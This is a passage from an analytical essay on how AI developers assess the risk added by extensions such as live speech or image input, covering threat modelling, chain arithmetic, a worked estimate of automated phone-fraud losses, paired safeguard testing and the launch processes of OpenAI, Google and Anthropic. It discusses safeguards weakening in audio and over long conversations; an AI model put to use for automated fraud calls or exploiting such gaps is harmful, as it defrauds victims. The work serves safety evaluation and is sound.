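This more directly addresses the problem of small increases in risk adding up, because someone has to report the absolute level of risk. But the policy sets no level at which the board or the trust must refuse, and the company itself judges whether a comparison played a "major" role. An extension that adds 5% would probably never reach the board on its own.

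Anthropic's rules on rivals have loosened over time. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 policy allowed the company to relax its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could consider lower safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It makes a serious argument that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened.

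For an extension, a company could repair most of the flaw by reporting two comparisons. Comparing the extended model with the same model without the feature would show what the feature adds, and comparing it with what was available at a fixed date would show how far the total risk had risen. The limit should apply to the total, so that small steps count against it. Each year, though, testers will find it harder to recreate the conditions of a fixed date such as 2021 and to recruit people who have never learned anything from a chatbot. Even with a fixed date, the combined risk from many companies could rise while each stays within its own limit. Williams and colleagues think this is especially likely if no regulator or other body monitors the combined risk.

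## Working out how an extension could change a route to harm

With a baseline chosen, the developer has to find out where the extension would make a difference to someone who wants to do harm. Threat modelling offers a short procedure for this:

1. Name the actor and the harm.
2. List the steps the actor must complete to cause it.
3. Find the step that limits the actor now.
4. Work out what the extension does to that step.
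5. Work out what defenders would notice.

The analysis starts with the actor because a feature that is useless to one person can be valuable to another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines each scenario by its actor, target and kind of attack. The choice of actor also affects which tests are worth running. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that every kind of test relies on assumptions about the attacker. Automated question sets, for instance, are poor at imitating the back-and-forth exchanges of real misuse, and live speech makes those exchanges easier.

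A developer should not leave the choice of harms to one specialist. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts picked their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, and even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists.

To run a fake helpdesk, a scammer has to obtain phone numbers, get people to answer, hold a convincing conversation, persuade the victim to pay, and move the money before a bank stops it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a helpful rule for listing the steps of a cyberattack, which is to include only steps whose failure would ruin the whole attack.

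The limiting step is often the one least likely to succeed, but it can also be the one that takes the most money or time. In a study that Murray and colleagues summarise in their methodology paper, Rodriguez and colleagues treated any step that takes at least 10% of a cyberattacker's resources as a bottleneck, then measured how much AI reduced the resources it required. Steps that nearly always succeed deserve little attention. If a step already succeeds 85% of the time, help with it can raise the overall chance of success by at most 18%.

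An extension may make the limiting step in a route to harm easier, cheaper or faster, or it may not affect that step. If a swindler's main difficulty is moving the money, a better AI-generated voice won't help him much.

### The arithmetic of a chain

When a harm requires every step to succeed, the chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps:

*P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Each chance is conditional, so p₂ is the chance of completing the second step for someone who has already completed the first.

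If a harm requires three steps whose chances of success are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.01 (invented numbers), an attempt succeeds 0.4% of the time. An extension that raises the first step's chance to 0.7 increases the overall chance of success by 40%, to 0.56%, which is still tiny because almost everyone who reaches the last step fails there. If the extension instead raised the last step's chance to 0.05, the overall chance would rise fivefold, to 2%.

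The chance of completing a two-step attack is the success rate of the first step multiplied by the conditional success rate of the second, meaning the rate among people who completed the first. Suppose half of all attackers can complete both steps and the other half can complete neither. Each step has an overall success rate of 50%, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true figure is 50%, because everyone who completes the first step also completes the second. A tester who measures each step on a different group of people and multiplies the averages may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

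Some steps can be completed by more than one method. If an attacker can try two independent methods that work with chances *a* and *b*, and either is enough, the chance of completing the step is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Adding a method that works 30% of the time to one that works 60% of the time raises the chance from 60% to 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points rather than 30. If the attacker has time for only one method, he will use the one that works 60% of the time, and the new method adds nothing.

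The number of attempts matters as well. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm to expect from each route in a year as

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

They do this with and without AI and add up the differences across all routes. Suppose an attacker has $100,000, and each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 0.4% chance of success. He can expect 0.4 successes. The improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 in the earlier example would raise that to 0.56. If the extension instead only cut the cost of an attempt to $100, he could make 1,000 attempts and expect four successes. Lowering the cost of each attempt can help an attacker far more than raising its chance of success, but only if he can keep trying. A fraudster can fail thousands of times, but someone planning an act of mass violence may get only one attempt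 before the police arrive.

### Telephone fraud with live speech

A company that wants to add speech to its text model can estimate the effect on telephone fraud from four numbers: how many calls a gang makes, the share that people answer, the share of answered calls that succeed, and the average loss per successful call.

Published figures exist for two of them. According to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, 19% of Americans generally answer calls from unknown numbers, which can stand in for the share of calls answered. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites Federal Trade Commission figures for the median reported loss to phone fraud in the United States, which was $1,835 in 2025. The mean is probably higher, because a few victims lose a great deal.

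Experiments are a poor guide to how often real victims pay. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), automated callers completed 36% of their scams, but for many of the scams most failures came from transcription errors. The figure therefore reflects how well the software worked more than how often victims would pay, so the call numbers and success rates below are illustrative.

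| | Human callers | Automated live speech | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a day | 1,000 | 20,000 | Illustrative |
| Share answered | 19% | 19% | Published, used as a stand-in |
| Share of answered calls that succeed | 0.5% | 0.2% | Illustrative |
| Loss per success | $1,835 | $1,835 | Published median |
| **Loss a day** | **$1,743** | **$13,946** | Product of the above |

In this example, an automated conversation is less than half as effective as one with a human caller, but the daily loss rises eightfold because the gang makes twenty times as many calls. The success rate is invented, but the direction of the result does not depend much on it. At that volume, automated calls do more damage than human callers as long as they defraud more than one in 4,000 of the people who answer.

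The gang could also afford the calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), a study of phishing by voice, an automated fraud call cost about $0.39. Altwlkany and colleagues note that callers pay nothing for unanswered calls, so 3,800 answered calls a day would cost about $1,480.

The same feature would help a different actor in another way. An operator may already play recorded messages to millions of people, but a recording cannot answer a suspicious listener's questions. Live speech could, so it would raise his success rate rather than the number of calls he makes. Assessors who considered only gangs with human callers would miss this.

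If 250 gangs switched from human callers to live speech, the added loss would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Americans reported losing to phone fraud in 2025. Each month, the gangs would make about 150 million calls, only 6% of the 2.56 billion robocalls Americans already receive. The added loss would fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI's 2025 framework defines it, since it would have to be about 90 times larger to reach even $100 billion. The roughly 600,000 separate frauds also would not count as the single incident that the 2026 threshold requires.

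Live speech also gives the developer more chances to detect fraud. A swindler who wants a script from a text model may need to ask only once, whereas one who runs his calls through the developer's product sends it thousands of fraudulent conversations a day. If the developer recognised one in a hundred of these conversations and then closed the account, an account would last for about 100 answered calls and bring in about $370. Losing accounts at that rate would seriously hinder him if new ones were slow or expensive to open, but not if he could open one in a minute with a stolen card.

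Phone companies are in a weaker position. The United States and Canada have required them to verify callers' numbers since 2021, but Altwlkany and colleagues report that the rules have not been effective, partly because the system cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad.

### Extensions that are harmless on their own

Because the chances of success at each step of a route multiply, two extensions can add little risk separately and a lot together. Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that a capability may be below the level of concern until someone combines it with another. For example, a gang that speaks no Polish can do little to defraud Polish speakers by phone with a model that speaks only English, or with one that writes Polish but cannot speak it. A model with both extensions, speech and Polish, can hold the whole conversation. Altwlkany and colleagues observe that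 callers can already combine translation tools with speech software to produce audio in languages they do not understand.

Suppose losses from such calls are $10,000 a year, and either extension alone would multiply them by four, while both together would multiply them by sixteen. Each extension alone would add $30,000 a year. Both together would raise losses to $160,000, an increase of $150,000 rather than the $60,000 you would get by adding the two separate increases.

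Whether the company notices depends on how it organises the tests. If it launches Polish first and then tests speech on the updated product, it will see losses rise from $40,000 to $160,000. If two teams work at the same time and each tests its own feature on the old product, each will accurately report a rise of $30,000.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five extensions can be combined in 26 different groups of two or more. The list of steps helps to narrow these down. Extensions that help with different steps of the same route multiply each other's effects, so those pairs should be tested first. Extensions that offer different ways to complete the same step mostly overlap. This approach will miss some interactions, and Ziosi and colleagues list capturing such interdependencies among the unsolved problems of AI risk modelling.

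### Which routes a framework counts

Telephone fraud shows how OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk work in practice. A risk must meet all of them.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Fraud by live speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The path is clear, but it leads to a lesser harm |
| Measurable | Existing or possible tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful |
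| Severe | A plausible threat model that would produce severe harm | No |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach with older tools at that scale or cost, or for that kind of actor | Arguably yes, because of the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Each victim feels it at once, but banks and developers can respond as the total grows |

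The criteria select whole areas of risk, so OpenAI cannot use them to judge whether a given extension increases the risk within an area. It relies instead on the threat models and capability thresholds it sets for each area it tracks.

The measurability criterion is a problem for dangers that are real but hard to test. Murray and colleagues found a lack of suitable benchmarks for social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information), which they acknowledge as a weakness of their cyber models. OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

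Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines a critical capability level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need. An extension therefore matters most when it adds the last capability a path requires. For example, if a path required both skilled persuasion and live conversation, a persuasive text model would have both once it gained speech.

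The published levels do not list these sets. Google defines its level for cyberattacks, for example, only as enough uplift to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", so outsiders cannot check whether a particular extension completes a path. In April 2026 Google introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

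For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues classify Google's threshold as outcome-based and OpenAI's as capability-based. An extension that only multiplied the number of attempts could in principle push a model over Google's threshold by raising expected harm. OpenAI's High level partly covers such extensions, since it includes removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up.

### Putting numbers on the steps

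Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate risks from chains of events. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to a reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts then assign a probability to each event and combine these probabilities.

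The method suits machines that fail in ways engineers can list beforehand. Jackson and colleagues think it would need substantial adaptation to suit language models, because people use the models in open-ended settings and cannot see how they reach their answers. Human attackers make the method even harder to apply because they change tactics when one stops working. In an adaptation by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors trace paths from a system's features to harms in society, place each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability, and record their assumptions.

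Murray and colleagues built numerical models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these numbers assuming attackers get no significant help from AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve progressively harder test problems.

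Human experts supplied the second set of estimates for one model, of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each number, nine cybersecurity specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they thought plausible, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their answers at a workshop and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses. The work was slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates for this model alone, so a language model playing five different experts supplied those estimates for the other models.

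In seven of the nine models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. But the specialists disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. This disagreement makes it harder to judge an extension such as cheap live speech, which would do much of its harm through the number of calls. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

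The evidence is thinner for biological risks. Anterola and colleagues applied their own method to biology and concluded that the data could not support a numerical threshold. Forecasters have still estimated the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median was 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

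Individual forecasts vary widely around such medians. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Experts have also underestimated models' test scores and overestimated their practical help. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in a real laboratory with the language models of mid-2025. The median forecast was that 27% would complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did. These forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved noticeably closer together once they had seen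 the laboratory results and one another's predictions. A risk model that converts test scores into real-world success may therefore be wrong about either the scores or the practical help they imply.

These disagreements matter less when an extension changes only one factor in the product, because the other factors cancel out when a developer calculates the ratio of the risk with the extension to the risk without it. An expert who puts the chance of a disaster at 0.005% and another who puts it at 1% can therefore agree that an extension raises it by 40%. They may still disagree about whether to launch, because the increase is 0.002 percentage points on one estimate and 0.4 on the other.

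## Testing the model with and without the extension

A developer can run a paired test to find out how much an extension changes a step in a route to harm. Testers give the model the same tasks with and without the extension. They keep everything else the same, including the model's version, its tools, the effort they put in and how they mark the answers. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from the extension.

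Testing with and without the extension is straightforward when a company adds live speech to an unchanged text model, because testers can type each request and then speak it. It is harder if the developer has retrained the model on audio, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because turning off the sound does not bring back the old model. Testers then need to compare speech with text on the new model to see what speaking adds, and compare the new model with the old one in text to see what the retraining changed.

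The test also needs the right "off" condition. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that its newer voice system, GPT-Live, did as well as or better than its previous voice mode in nearly all the areas it assessed. That comparison helps in deciding whether to replace one voice mode with another, but it doesn't show what voice adds to text.

Testing the model on the same tasks with and without the extension makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model refuses 380 of 400 harmful requests in writing and 368 of the same 400 aloud, a drop of 3 percentage points. If testers treated these as two unrelated sets of requests, the 95% interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) would run from a rise of 0.4 points to a drop of 6.4, so the drop could easily be due to chance. But testers can also compare the two outcomes for each request. If the model refused 16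 requests only in writing and 4 only aloud, the interval narrows to a drop of between 0.8 and 5.2 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

### Ability, safeguards and people

A developer needs to measure three things separately.

| Measurement | Version to test | Result to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | One that rarely refuses | Scores on dangerous tasks |
| How well safeguards carry over | The finished product, with its filters | Share of harmful requests that succeed |
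| What people achieve with it | Depends on whether the threat model assumes they can get past the safeguards | Share of people who complete a task |

An extension can make a model less able to answer dangerous questions but more willing to. For example, a model might answer 60% of dangerous questions correctly when it doesn't refuse, but refuse 90% of them in text, so a criminal gets a correct answer 6% of the time. With speech, transcription errors cut its accuracy to 50%, but it refuses only 70% of the questions. The criminal now gets a correct answer 15% of the time, two and a half times as often as in text.

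For safeguards, it is better to count failures than successes. In one comparison, the GPT-4o system card reports scores for avoiding unsafe answers of 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio, which OpenAI described as strong transfer. These scores mean that 5% of answers were unsafe in text and 7% in audio, a 40% increase.

The finished product may also include more than one model. GPT-Live can hand complex work to OpenAI's other models, so OpenAI tested it with this feature switched on. Testers who examined only the voice model would have missed whatever the other models could contribute.

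### Converting old tests

The quickest way to test an extension is to convert the large collections of written tests that developers already have. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o, using text-to-speech to turn its existing questions into audio. It also reused its existing marking tools, and in most cases marked a transcript of the model's reply.

Some questions, such as those containing equations or computer code, are awkward to read aloud, and if the model gets one wrong, testers cannot easily tell whether the model or the reading software caused the error. Synthetic readers also speak more clearly than many real callers. OpenAI tested 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour. This partly addresses the concern about accents, but not the concern about noise, interruptions or emotion. A transcript of the reply also leaves out its tone and any sound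 effects.

A developer could check how much this matters by having people record a few hundred of the same requests in kitchens, cars and busy offices. If the model refused these recordings as often as the synthetic ones, the larger synthetic test would be more believable.

Conversion is least useful for tasks that only the extension makes possible. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the 279 questions in a virology test because they require images. If the company later added image input and reran only the 107 written questions, it would miss the image questions, which are the most likely to show a change.

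Converted tests also tend to consist of one question and one answer, while a live conversation can last an hour. If a model had a 1% chance of giving in each time a caller pressed it, and each attempt were independent, a caller who pressed it 60 times would succeed about 45% of the time. Testers therefore need some long conversations, in both speech and text, to see whether the safeguards weaken over time.

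### How hard the testers try

A test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do, so OpenAI, in its framework, asks testers to match what a capable attacker could do. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, and it uses the model's highest settings and the best available scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also try fine-tuning the model, because attackers could do the same.

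OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. Someone with a better method may get the model to complete a task that the testers could not. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. On one biology task, Reflection AI found that Beam averaged 27.9%, but scored 51.6% when testers counted the best of three attempts at each problem.

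A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that such tests are meant to establish an upper bound on what a model could do. The criticism is fair, because a developer needs to know that bound before calling a model safe. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account and reassesses its tests as methods improve, but it still has to judge how much better an attacker might do.

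The problem is worse in a paired test, because the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the true difference. Suppose a model can complete 50% of a set of tasks from text and 60% when it can also see images. Testers with years of practice in writing text prompts, but only two weeks with images, might reach 48% with text alone and 45% with images added. Both figures are valid lower bounds, yet the extension appears to reduce ability by 3 percentage points when it adds 10. Spending equal hours on each version may not make up for the testers' unequal experience. Testers should keep working on each version until further effort stops improving its score, and report how close they came to that point.

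OpenAI divides its tests into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated, and the company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. Deep dives include laboratory studies, assessments by outsiders and attempts by experts to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive if it is still unsure after seeing the automated results.

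A developer can automatically run thousands of tasks, each with and without the extension. Studies with people take much longer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, puts the time for ethical review, experiments and interpretation at weeks to months. Developers can save these studies for steps where the extension changes the automated scores or where no automated test exists.

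### Ruling out an increase

A study with people may find "no significant increase" because it was too small to detect one. Suppose 10 of 40 people succeed at a task without an extension, and 12 of another 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 5 percentage points, from 25% to 30%, which is not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −15 to +25 points, so the extension might make people much less successful or double their success rate. The study is therefore very weak evidence that the extension is safe.

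A developer that wants to rule out an increase must first decide how large an increase it could accept. It can then estimate how many people it needs in each group:

*n ≈ 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

Here *p* is the success rate without the extension and *d* is the largest acceptable increase. The 1.96 comes from using a 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of *d* if the extension makes no difference. With a success rate of 25% and a limit of 10 percentage points, the trial needs about 300 people per group. Halving the limit to 5 points raises this to about 1,200.

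The limit should come from the threat model. If 200 people a year would attempt a crime, and each success cost victims $500,000, a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate would add $10 million a year in losses. A developer that could accept at most that much would set its limit at 10 points. But if each success cost $5 billion, the same $10 million would allow a rise of only 0.001 points, and no practical trial could rule out a rise that small. For harms that severe, a developer has to rely mainly on other evidence and on its safeguards.

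It should also write the limit down before anyone sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that the extension happens to meet. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set their criteria in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants, who had limited training, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased AI model. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. Uplift counted as material if a rating rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after correcting for the many ratings compared.

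Only the radiological plans met the standard for material uplift. Amazon added training against the problem and updated its content filter. In a repeat study, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

The rule is clear, but it passes any extension that isn't shown to be dangerous. Each group had between 35 and 49 people per type of weapon, and the correction made significance harder to reach, so the study could easily have missed a real increase. To show that an extension is safe, a developer needs a rule that requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. With 12 successes against 10, the extension passes the Amazon test because the rise is not significant, but it would fail this stricter rule with a 10-point limit because the interval extends to 25.

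OpenAI reasoned in this second way when it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Researchers' usual standards can also be poorly suited to safety tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. This protects against announcing benefits that don't exist, but in a safety test it would make a real increase in danger even easier to miss. The paper also recommends reporting the size of an effect with an interval, which is more useful here because readers can then apply their own limit.

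### What trials with novices have found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practical laboratory work. It reports the trial whose results forecasters had overestimated. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that together resembled the production of a virus.

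Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data make an increase of more than about seven percentage points unlikely, so the trial would have passed a 10-point limit even though AI might have more than doubled the success rate. When success is rare, a limit on the ratio is safer than one in percentage points.

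Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Partial progress was more informative. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the trial cannot rule out that it gave none.

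The effect was much larger on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The study was only partly randomised, because ten of its 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern.

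The resources available to the comparison group can erase even a large effect. In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the group with AI scored 0.53, while the group without AI scored 0.58. They suspect that AI would have helped mainly in finding the paper.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with AI averaged 0.25. Because novices may not use the models well, a trial with inexperienced users may underestimate what practised ones could do.

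There is less evidence in cybersecurity. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI system in practice challenges. A single case can show how a novice works with such a system, but not how much the system improves people's performance on average.

### Whether any trial isolated an extension

Hong et al., Zhang et al. and Gupta et al. each compared access to whole models with ordinary online research. None of these trials compared a model with the same model plus one new feature, so their results cannot show what speech or image input contributed.

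Reflection AI compared two models by having ten novices use Beam and ten use Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial cannot support this, because no participants worked with only the internet. It was also very small. If one in ten Beam users in the trial made some progress, the true share could be as high as about 45%. The conclusion was too strong even though the company acknowledged the small sample and used the trial as only one part of its assessment.

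Hong and colleagues came closest to studying an extension, because they recorded how often participants uploaded images. About 60% of the AI group uploaded at least one, and people who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But participants chose when to upload, and those who were struggling may have uploaded more often, which could hide a benefit.

Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and the researchers suggest that demonstration may teach laboratory technique better than text. If they are right, a model that could use video of a novice's hands to correct mistakes might help more than one that only had more biology knowledge.

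To test this, researchers could randomly assign novices to use the internet alone, the internet and a text-only model, or the internet and the same model with image input. Comparing the last two groups would measure the effect of the extension, and comparing the first and last would measure the total effect of AI. The researchers would need to keep the model unchanged, whereas Hong's participants received new models during the trial. They would also need to stop the text-only group from using another company's image feature.

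Such a trial would be large. In Hong's study, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells. Ruling out a 10-point rise from that level would take about 340 people per group, more than four times as many as Hong's study had. Researchers could need fewer people if each participant did one task with the extension and a similar one without it, in random order because people improve with practice. In Amazon's study, one group wrote plans without AI and revised them with it on a second day. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of any improvement may have come from the extra day. Even with a random order, someone who learns a technique from the image feature will remember it when doing the later task without it, which would make the extension look less helpful than it is.

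## Reaching the decision by expert judgement or structured analysis

Once testers have finished, someone has to decide whether the extension can launch. The simplest approach is informal judgement, in which a few knowledgeable people examine the feature and discuss it. A structured method adds written threat models, limits chosen in advance and a fixed order of review. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish structured methods, but at each company a small number of people still make the final judgement.

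### Who decides at each company

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the case | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Unnamed staff | Internal subject experts |
| Reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate governance function" | Other staff, and usually outside experts |
| Approves it | Chief executive or a designee | The same governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
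| Oversees the decision | A committee of the board | Unnamed | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which learn of it afterwards |

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every launch. If it added speech to a model between reports, the decision would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving "relevant" deployments.

Google uses test scores mainly as an early warning. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the capability levels that worry it. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the corresponding capability level and plan a response, usually stronger safeguards. But if they judge that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has reached it.

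If a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case arguing that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and people can disagree about that balance even when they agree about the test results.

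At OpenAI, test scores inform what the company calls a holistic judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this process for Astra's biological abilities. The company compared four test scores with "indicative thresholds" based on how well human experts do. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated scores that count refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
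|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's raw scores beat two thresholds, and its adjusted scores beat three. OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative. It considered the scores alongside attempts at misuse, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies, and decided to treat Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

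The thresholds also depend on judgement. OpenAI set the thresholds for three new tests of Critical biological ability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the task difficult. On one test about proteins, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. A different group of experts might have set that threshold at 0.45 or 0.75.

### Why Anthropic moved from fixed levels to argued cases

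Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to apply a specific set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a certain level of ability. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them first. Staff instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold.

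Version 3, published in February 2026, went further by dropping the list of controls Anthropic will need for future models. It instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and which attackers the argument should cover.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, especially in biology. Its models passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Anthropic also believed it might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help from governments and other companies.

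Williams and Freund describe a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

But Anthropic also credits fixed levels with leading it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse. Arguments create their own bad incentive, because a company that judges its own case has reason to find it convincing. Williams and Freund point out that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information outsiders would need to assess the risk.

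### When nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold

Suppose a threshold corresponds to a score of 50, and testers estimate that a model's true ability lies between 40 and 55. A company that waits for proof would change nothing, while one that follows a precautionary rule would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, because it cannot rule out a score above 50.

The precaution is worth its cost if

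*p × L > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* is the harm that stronger safeguards would be expected to prevent if it has, and *C* is the cost of those safeguards. If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm, they are worth adding whenever *p* is above 1%. When the potential harm is severe, it is therefore usually a mistake to wait for proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

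All three companies have used some version of this rule. A model reaches one of Google's thresholds if Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has applied the rule "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than promising to apply it every time.

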